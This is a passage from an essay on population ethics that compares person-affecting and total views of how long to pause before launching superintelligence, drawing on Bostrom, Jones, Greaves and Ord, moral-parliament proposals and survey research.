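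With a constant 0.75% annual risk of death, the formula gives a wait of about 11 years, instead of eight months, when the initial risk from AI is 20%. This overcorrects a little, because it assumes that people don't age and have an average of 133 years left to live.

A life table solves the problem by letting the hazard rise as people get older. With the death rates used earlier, the yearly hazard for the group of people now alive rises from 0.7% today to about 1.2% in 15 years, and reaches Bostrom's 2.5% only after about 40 years. The condition for launching stays the same, except that $m_0$ is now the group's hazard at the time of the launch. The table compares our results with his for a risk that falls by 10% a year.

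| What counts | From 20%, Bostrom's hazard | From 20%, life table | From 50%, Bostrom's hazard | From 50%, life table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9 years | 9.4 years | 16 years |
| The same, discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11 years | 11.3 years | 17 years |
| Discounted, and life twice as good after launch | none | 2 years | 6.7 years | 10 years |

With realistic death rates, a person-affecting view supports a considerably longer wait than Bostrom's tables suggest. If only years of life count, it implies accepting a 7.7% risk of extinction in the 20% case, rather than 18.6%, though most people would still find a 7.7% risk appalling.

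The last row falls so sharply because survivors also lose from delay. With 3% discounting, a year's delay makes everyone's life after the launch worth about 3% less. The extra year of ordinary life before the launch makes up for that loss if life afterward is no better than it is now, but for only half of it if life afterward is twice as good. The remaining loss falls on all eight billion people and is larger than the loss from the deaths. The case for speed therefore depends more on wanting better lives sooner than on preventing deaths.

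The advice to pause briefly once the system exists is less sensitive to the error. In Bostrom's example of a system that already exists, the risk starts at 20% and safety progress slows to 5% a year after 16 months. Counting years of life at the real death rates, launching after 16 months is still best. If the risk starts at 50%, though, the best pause is 6.3 years, while Bostrom gets 16 months when he includes discounting, better lives and diminishing returns.

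### A rule of thumb

On a view that counts only people now alive, a year of delay does about as much good as harm if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by 0.75 percentage points. At the real death rate, about 0.75% of people die during that year and lose nearly everything the therapy would have given them. Lowering the risk by 0.75 points saves the same share of people on average.

The exact figure is lower, because people who die during the wait lose the therapy only if the launch would have succeeded. With a 20% risk, this reduces the figure to 0.6 points. It falls a little further because the therapy would not prevent every death. But it rises as today's population ages, to more than one point after 15 years and about two after 35.

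By this rule, a ten-year pause must cut risk by roughly eight percentage points to be worthwhile. That fits Barnett's judgements, reported earlier, that a decade's delay is not worth a one-point cut and that a year's delay is clearly worth a ten-point cut. The rule also shows why the death rate Bostrom assumes matters so much in the 20% case. Safety research there cuts risk by about two points in the first year. Deaths cancel nearly all of that gain at his assumed rate, but less than a third of it at the real rate.

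### The same question on the total view

The same reasoning gives a launch date for the total view, in a calculation of our own. It keeps Bostrom's assumption about safety progress but replaces deaths with $d$, the share of all future value that each year of delay loses. If a catastrophe would destroy the whole future, the expected value of launching at time $t$, as a share of what a safe launch today would achieve, is

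$$V(t) = \bigl(1-p_0e^{-rt}\bigr)\,e^{-dt}$$

This is greatest at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{p_0\,(d+r)}{d}\right]$$

Nothing in this formula corresponds to the years people live before the launch, because those years are negligible beside the whole future.

If the only loss from waiting is a billionth of the future each year, as on the simplest estimate of wasted starlight, then the wait is about 160 years when the risk starts at 20%. By then the risk is below one in 100 million. Starting at 50% adds only about nine years, which is how long the risk takes to fall from 50% to 20%.

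The wait is much shorter if humanity could die out from other causes in the meantime. Suppose that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers add up to a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and that a successful launch would end them. Each year of waiting then loses 0.1% of the future on average, a million times as much as is lost in starlight. The wait falls to about 29 years.

| View | Wait from 20% risk | Risk accepted at launch | Wait from 50% risk |
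|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, Bostrom's hazard | 8 months | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| People alive now, life table | 9 years | 7.7% | 16 years |
| Total view, other extinction risks of 0.1% a year | 29 years | 0.9% | 38 years |
| Total view, no other extinction risks | 160 years | about 1 in 100 million | 169 years |

The last two rows are useful only for showing how far apart the views are, not as advice. Safety research will not keep removing a tenth of the remaining risk for 160 years, and no test could distinguish a risk of one in 100 million from one in a million. If safety progress stopped after 30 years, someone who held the total view and expected no other dangers would launch then, at a risk of about 0.8%, because waiting longer would not lower the risk.

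Slower progress doesn't necessarily bring the views closer together. In the example where the system exists now and safety gains fade to 2% a year, the person-affecting wait from a 20% risk was 16 months. On the total view, the wait is about 33 years if other extinction risks are 0.1% a year, and more than 700 years without those risks. Even slow safety gains can justify waiting on the total view, whereas someone who counts only people now alive would stop waiting once the faster gains ended.

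The best delay on the total view therefore depends mostly on how safe the world is without superintelligence. If other dangers carried a 1% chance of extinction every year, it would be only about eight years, with AI risk starting at 20%. On a person-affecting view, it would be about three and a half years, because that view counts ordinary deaths on top of the danger of extinction. The ten-million-year figure discussed earlier is the longest delay worth accepting for a one-off gain of one percentage point, whereas these formulas give the point at which to stop waiting for further gains.

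### Two related models

A model Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom cites, has the same structure as the impersonal formula. In it, humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes, plus a one-time risk when it launches superintelligence. The best time to launch is when the chance of a safe launch is growing each year by a percentage equal to the yearly risk from other causes. If that risk is 0.1% a year and launch risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when launch risk is just under 1%.

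Under the same condition, anyone whose own survival is less secure than humanity's would accept a higher risk. A government that saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch once the risk from AI fell to just under 9%. Better safety methods might therefore lead such a government to launch too early. If researchers lowered the risk from 15% to 8%, the government would stop waiting, even though humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

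In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Chad Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth and longer lives. He adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, including people who haven't been born today, and gives less weight to later welfare. His approach is closer to the total view than to Bostrom's. But in the model that includes longer lives, the choice is between using AI now and never using it.

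The acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra wealth loses value as people get richer. On one common assumption, raising economic growth from 2% to 10% a year justifies only a 4.9% risk of extinction. Even infinite wealth justifies only 7.1%, because a person can enjoy only so much of it. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk with 10% growth rises to 29%. Jones explains that longer life and extinction are "in the same units" because both change how long people live, so rising wealth doesn't make one matter less relative to the other.

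Discounting the future less can lead Jones's planner to accept a higher risk of extinction. If AI brings infinite wealth but no medical progress, less discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, since extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, less discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Jones illustrates why with a world where the same number of people are born every year but live twice as long. That world always contains twice as many people, and a utilitarian who does not discount would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for that.

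This is consistent with the total view's patience because the options differ. If humanity must choose once and for all, refusing AI deprives every future generation of longer lives, whereas if it can wait, only the few generations born before the launch miss out. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI while its risk can still be lowered, and that calculations like his apply once it can't. A person who holds the total view should therefore strongly support a long but temporary pause and may strongly oppose a permanent ban.

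*The AI Dilemma*, an extension of this work on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the option of pausing. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the code behind the table of best pauses. The program had settled on solutions that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The corrected version found worthwhile pauses in some cases. This kind of mistake is easy to make in such models because a short pause can look useless even when a longer one would be worthwhile.

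### The old and the young

The best waiting time varies widely around the average from person to person. Suppose again that safety improves by 10% a year and only years of life count. Someone in their eighties, with a 10% chance of dying each year, would gain from an immediate launch if the risk were below about 48%. A 20-year-old facing a 20% risk would do best to wait roughly 20 years.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it succeeds. The old and sick are also the least able to wait. He doesn't calculate how much sooner the launch should be. Jones finds a similar pattern for wealth, since an extra pound does more for a poor person, who may therefore accept more danger to get it. Both arguments depend on the benefits reaching poor people, which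 Bostrom and Jones assume in their models.

Whether old people are worse off than young ones is also debatable. They have fewer years ahead of them, but they have already had more. Bostrom rejects the idea that past years weaken a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he thinks the younger one has no stronger claim to it. That seems right for people who would die at the same age. The example is less relevant to an 85-year-old and a 20-year-old when a hasty launch might kill both, since the younger one could die having lived about a quarter as long. Bostrom prefers to compare how long people's whole lives would be without superintelligence. In rich countries, he expects this to favour speed slightly, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress anyway.

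### Consent

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk. The surgery comparison makes the omission more noticeable, since surgeons may not operate on unwilling patients just because it would raise their life expectancy.

Jan Kulveit made a similar criticism, that the analysis leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner rather than the patient. Bostrom replied that a patient who has the final say may still want someone to work out the risks, and that the analysis doesn't settle who ought to decide. This is a fair defence of the calculation, since a launch can be good for most people and still be wrong to impose on them. But it also means that a waiting time in one of the tables isn't enough to decide whether to launch,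 and Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### What people want besides long lives

Haggstrom also doubts that people want what the model maximises. He suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, and answers to such an unfamiliar question might change with the wording. Still, if a person's welfare depends partly on getting what they want, a model based only on the length and quality of life may be wrong about their interests.

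Many people want their children to outlive them, for example. Bostrom accepts that grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but replies that younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and thinks the two roughly cancel out. They might among people now alive. But many people also hope for grandchildren who have not been born yet, and no concern for earlier generations offsets that hope, because superintelligence can't help the dead. Haggstrom's complaint about future generations therefore has force even in a model meant to serve only existing people, since he is one of them.

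Nobody knows how strong such concerns are. In the comments on the paper, one reader cited falling birth rates and rising emissions as evidence that people care little about posterity. Another replied that governments plan decades ahead on climate change and centuries ahead on nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on these than on benefits for current citizens. All this evidence concerns how much people will sacrifice to make later lives somewhat better. A person could refuse higher fuel taxes and still be horrified by the prospect of no later lives at all.

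Even a modest concern for posterity would lengthen the waiting times a great deal. One reader of Bostrom's paper supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. By our calculation, accepting that loss would extend the wait in the basic 20% case from eight months to about 11 years and lower the risk at launch from 18.6% to 6.4%. With the life table, the wait would grow from nine years to about 24, and the risk would fall to 1.6%. Near the best date, waiting somewhat longer makes little difference to life expectancy, so people who count mainly themselves can make their descendants much safer while giving up little.

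Other readers thought the model was too optimistic about failure. Its worst outcome is a quick death, but they pointed out that a badly controlled superintelligence might leave people alive in permanent servitude or misery. If some failures would be worse than death, even a purely self-interested person should wait longer than the formula suggests.

Bostrom thought the person-affecting view was worth working out as one part of a more complicated position, as he had earlier done with the impersonal view. He said he was not defending the person-affecting view as correct, or as what he would accept after weighing everything. Some critics replied that the paper's memorable phrases would spread more widely than its qualifications. That is a reasonable worry about how people will use the paper, but it isn't evidence that the arithmetic is wrong.

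A more basic limit is that the model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of a random 10% of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can stand for the share of the population that a launch would kill. One reader therefore asked whether we should kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years. Most people would be revolted, partly because killing people is different from running a risk, and partly because the outcome would be so unequal. But extinction is worse in one way, because it leaves nobody to rebuild or have children. Jones makes the same simplification and notes that many people instinctively reject it. Rejecting it would lower the risk they are willing to accept.

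## What should someone do who is unsure which view is right?

Many people find both kinds of view partly convincing. The total view leads to the repugnant conclusion, and a view that counts only people now alive treats the loss of everyone who might come after them as no loss. Someone could reasonably give each view a 50% chance of being right and still have to decide whether to support a pause. The decision depends on how they combine the two views, and philosophers disagree about how to do so.

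Two hypothetical pauses show how much the method matters. Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. In one case, a one-year pause would lower the risk to 19%. In the other, safety research is slower, so the same reduction would take a ten-year pause. As in Bostrom's models, survivors of a successful launch live another 1,400 years on average, but here people die at today's rates during the pause.

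| Choice | Chance that the launch goes well | Expected remaining years for a person now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Launch today | 80% | 1,120 |
| One-year pause | 81% | 1,126 |
| Ten-year pause | 81% | 1,053 |

On the total view, both pauses are worthwhile, because one percentage point of safety is worth far more than avoiding a ten-year delay. If only people now alive count, the one-year pause is narrowly worthwhile, but the ten-year pause is a bad mistake because they would lose an average of 67 years each.

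One simple rule is to follow whichever theory seems most likely. This rule gives no answer if both views get 50%, and its answer can depend on how finely we divide the theories. Suppose someone has 40% *credence*, or confidence, in the total view and 60% in person-affecting views, spread evenly over six versions. Each version gets 10%, so this person would follow the total view and support the ten-year pause, even if the pause is wrong on all six versions.

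Some philosophers, including Harman, think that people should follow the true moral principles whether or not they know what those are, so uncertainty about basic principles makes no difference to what they ought to do (*Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This view may be correct, but it doesn't help anyone trying to decide about a pause.

### Weighing the stakes

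People lock their bicycles even when theft is unlikely, because losing a bicycle is much worse than turning a key. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord explore treating moral uncertainty the same way. For each option, we multiply the value each theory assigns to it by our credence in that theory, then add up the results. We choose the option with the highest total, called its *expected moral value*.

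In one of their examples, humanity has a million years left, with seven billion people alive at any time. That future contains seven quadrillion years of life, so one percentage point of safety is worth 70 trillion years on the total view. The ten-year pause costs people now alive about 560 billion years between them. At equal credence, the expected value of the pause in years of life is roughly

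$$0.5 \times 70 \text{ trillion} - 0.5 \times 0.56 \text{ trillion} \approx 35 \text{ trillion}$$

Someone who is unsure should therefore follow the total view and support the pause. To reject it, they would have to be more than 99% sure that only people now alive count, or more than 99.999% sure if humanity had a billion years left.

Greaves and Ord call this "overpowering". As the possible future population grows, the stakes on the total view grow without limit, while the stakes for people now alive stay the same. The average and variable-value views are also overpowered in a similar way, but critical-level views are not. Someone with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical-level view with threshold $\alpha$ should act as if they had 50% credence in a critical-level view with threshold $\alpha/5$. If that combined threshold were higher than the welfare of future people, they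 should favour a smaller future population.

The method requires a common unit, and there isn't always one between theories. Suppose population A has four people with an average welfare of 50, and population B has sixteen with an average of 25. Moving from A to B lowers the average by 25 and raises the total by 200, so B is better if we give the average and total views equal credence and treat their units as equal. But the average view doesn't specify how large its unit is compared with the total view's. If we multiply all its numbers by a million, A is better.

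For the ten-year pause, an extra year for Ruth is a natural unit for comparing the total view with a view that counts only people now alive. The two views can agree on the value of that year and disagree only about whether Ida's years count too. The method is much harder to apply to some other person-affecting views. Greaves and Ord leave out actualism and theories that rank outcomes in a circle, as comparativism can.

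The main objection is that a theory can control our decisions just because a great deal would be at stake if it were true. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you an enormous reward. However little you believe him, he can promise a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, even though doing so seems like a mistake.

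Ignoring tiny probabilities would deal with the mugger, but it wouldn't save the objection to the ten-year pause, because a 50% credence in the total view isn't tiny. Even 1% is more like the chance of a house fire, which people sensibly insure against. Greaves and Ord think an honest enquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in the total view or a critical-level view. But they also say it isn't unreasonable to see overpowering as a reason to reject the whole method. Someone who is 98% sure that a pause is a terrible mistake may well doubt a rule under which they should support it.

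### Giving each view an equal say

Another method puts the theories on a common scale, so that a theory doesn't get more influence because it assigns higher stakes. On both views, extinction today is scored 0 and a perfectly safe launch today is scored 1. Raising the chance of a safe launch by one percentage point is then worth 0.01 on the total view, however long the future is.

| Pause | Total view | Only people now alive | Average at equal credence |
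|---|---|---|---|
| One year | +0.010 | +0.005 | +0.007 |
| Ten years | +0.010 | −0.048 | −0.019 |

This method supports the one-year pause and rejects the ten-year one. Someone would need about 83% credence in the total view to support the ten-year pause. With equal credence in each view, the longest pause worth accepting for one percentage point of safety is about three and a half years.

But the choice of scale is hard to justify. Suppose we assign the total view's value of 1 to a future with a thousand times as many people as we expect, since such a future is possible. One percentage point of safety would then be worth only 0.00001, and someone would need more than 99.9% credence in the total view to support the ten-year pause. The scale has no natural top because, on the total view, a larger happy population is always better, so there is no best possible outcome.

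The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed setting each view's scale using only the available options. If the choice is between the ten-year pause and no pause, the two options then differ by exactly one unit on each view, so they tie when the person gives both views equal credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this approach can also lead someone to make a series of choices that is worse, on every theory they take seriously, than another series they could have made.

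A more sophisticated version makes each theory's values vary equally widely over all possible options. To measure that variation, we have to decide how much weight to give each of infinitely many options, and there may be no principled way to do so. Greaves and Ord conclude that with methods of this kind, "all bets are off" about whether the total view will prevail in practice.

### A moral parliament

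Bostrom (2009) proposed another approach, which he was working on with Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to your credence in that theory. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, suggest telling the delegates that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. Even a large majority then has a reason to make concessions, since a small group's favourite option might win. After the vote, the option with the most support wins, so an unpopular one can't win by chance. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but the delegates are imaginary and can be assumed to believe in the lottery.

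Suppose that 50 delegates represent the total view and 50 represent people now alive. If the proposal is a ten-year pause that gains one percentage point of safety, the second group could propose pausing instead at a time when research achieves more. In Bostrom's example of a system that already exists, the first 16 months of a pause lower the risk from 20% to 10.5%, while the next five years lower it only to 8.1%.

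Both groups want those first 16 months. After that, delegates for people now alive would launch. Delegates for the total view would wait about 33 years in all, if other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. If they can't agree, each group votes for its own date and expects a coin toss. By our calculation, both would do better with a compromise:

| Launch date | Chance that humanity survives until launch and the launch goes well | Expected remaining years for a person now alive |
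|---|---|---|
| After 16 months | 89.4% | about 1,240 |
| After 33 years | 92.2% | about 880 |
| Coin toss between the two | 90.8% | about 1,060 |
| After 6.3 years | 91.3% | about 1,220 |

A pause of 6.3 years is better than the coin toss for both groups, as any pause between about five and twenty years would be. Delegates could also trade concessions on one decision for concessions on another. Those who hold the total view lose little if the system arrives a few years early, provided that hurrying doesn't make it more dangerous, so they might agree to faster development in return for a pause once the system exists. The likely result is a pause that is short by the standards of the total view and comes when each month improves safety most.

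By contrast, weighing the raw stakes would mean waiting nearly the full 33 years. Newberry and Ord see this as a general advantage of the parliament, because maximising expected value tends to favour options that are excellent on one theory and barely acceptable on another, even when a decent compromise is available.

The main objection is that the parliament's answer depends on its rules. Bostrom called the idea a metaphor and "a bit under-determined". For example, if failed talks lead to a launch after 16 months instead of a coin toss, delegates for people now alive can get their favourite date by refusing to bargain. They then have no reason to compromise unless the other side can offer them something on another issue.

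Voting can also produce cycles. If three theories each have a third of the delegates, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. Letting the delegates settle every decision at once would avoid inconsistent choices, but nobody could work out what they would agree to. Newberry and Ord accept that this is a serious problem and argue that it is almost unavoidable in any method that stops high-stakes theories from dominating decisions.

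Some decisions allow a simpler compromise. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, discusses dividing charitable donations among causes in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend them. A donor with equal credence in both views could give half to AI safety and half to research on ageing. A government can't divide the launch of a superintelligence this way, but it could pay for medical research during a pause and so reduce the number of people who die waiting.

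### Rounding errors and missing people

Each view faces a serious objection about the people it neglects. One supporter of faster AI development argued online that if potential people have significant moral weight, and there could be more than $10^{23}$ of them, the billions now alive hardly count by comparison. He called this a ghastly moral stance and said he would reject it even if he thought AI was more dangerous than he does.

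The complaint is unfair in one sense. On the total view, Ruth's welfare counts as much as anyone else's, however many other people exist. A death in India is as bad as a death in Iceland, even though India has more people.

But the complaint is also about what large numbers can justify. On Bostrom's figures, the future could hold $10^{30}$ biological lives. Losing eight billion lives would then be worthwhile if it improved humanity's chance of that future by one in 100 billion billion, as long as enough people survived to carry on. A person can find that monstrous and still think future people matter.

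Counting only people now alive faces an equally serious objection, which is that it ignores everyone born later, however good or bad their lives would be. If seven billion people are born every century for a million years, there will be 70 trillion of them, more than 8,000 for each person now alive. One critic of Bostrom's 2026 paper compared its moral standpoint to that of a person willing to kill anyone who stood in the way of their goal.

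That comparison goes too far. On a view that counts everyone now alive, people should make sacrifices for billions of strangers, and some people who devote their lives to helping others sincerely hold it. But their preference for helping existing people over creating new ones is a better argument against a duty to have children than against the claim that extinction would destroy something of enormous value.

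### Could both views be partly right?

Someone who takes both complaints seriously may think that each view is partly right. Bostrom adopts a person-affecting standpoint in his 2026 analysis but does not endorse it as the whole truth. He thinks it might be one component of a more complex view, or one group in a moral parliament.

Such a *hybrid view* differs from uncertainty, because a person could be sure both that everyone counts and that people now alive have an extra claim. If the future lasts a million years, people now alive would have to count about 125 times as much as future people before the ten-year pause became a mistake. If it lasts a billion years, the figure rises to about 125,000.

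Another kind of hybrid adds a fixed value for humanity's survival, which doesn't grow with the number of future people. The ten-year pause is then worthwhile only if that value is at least about five times the value of 1,400 more years of life for everyone now alive. Someone who cared deeply about humanity's survival, but not quite that much, would support the one-year pause and reject the ten-year one.

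These two hybrids give very different answers, although each is meant to respect both present and future people. In 2003 Bostrom made a similar point about ethical views that mix utilitarianism with something else. Whether such a view puts safety first depends on the other element.

### What people say when asked

Surveys suggest that many people's intuitions don't fit either view neatly. *Population Ethical Intuitions* (2022), by the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues, reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, who on the whole thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. This is evidence against the idea that most people share Narveson's neutrality about making happy people.

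They didn't consistently follow the total view either. They cared about average as well as total welfare, and even preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world when this raised the average. When the researchers encouraged them to reflect, their preference for higher total welfare grew stronger.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert and colleagues studied attitudes to extinction among 2,507 people from Britain and the United States. They adapted Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. For someone who holds the total view and expects a long, good future, the difference between the second and third outcomes is far greater than the difference between the first and second, because only extinction prevents all later lives.

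Most participants thought humanity should prevent extinction, but only about 23% considered that second gap the larger one in the basic version of the question. The share rose when the researchers asked people to think about long-term consequences, and it became a majority when survival would lead to a utopian future. So people seem to think first of the deaths a catastrophe would cause, and to give more weight to lost generations when reminded of them.

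These findings are relevant to what policies the public might accept, and to Haggstrom's suspicion that Bostrom's model leaves out things people want. They don't show whether a ten-year pause is worth one percentage point of safety, because neither study had participants weigh a delayed cure against a small change in the risk of extinction.

A better survey couldn't settle the ethical question either. If a reminder about the long term changes people's answers, someone still has to argue that the second answer is wiser than the first. A majority can also be mistaken, as participants probably were when they approved of adding suffering people to raise an average. And a survey can reach only people who are already alive, while the dispute is about whether anyone else's interests should count.
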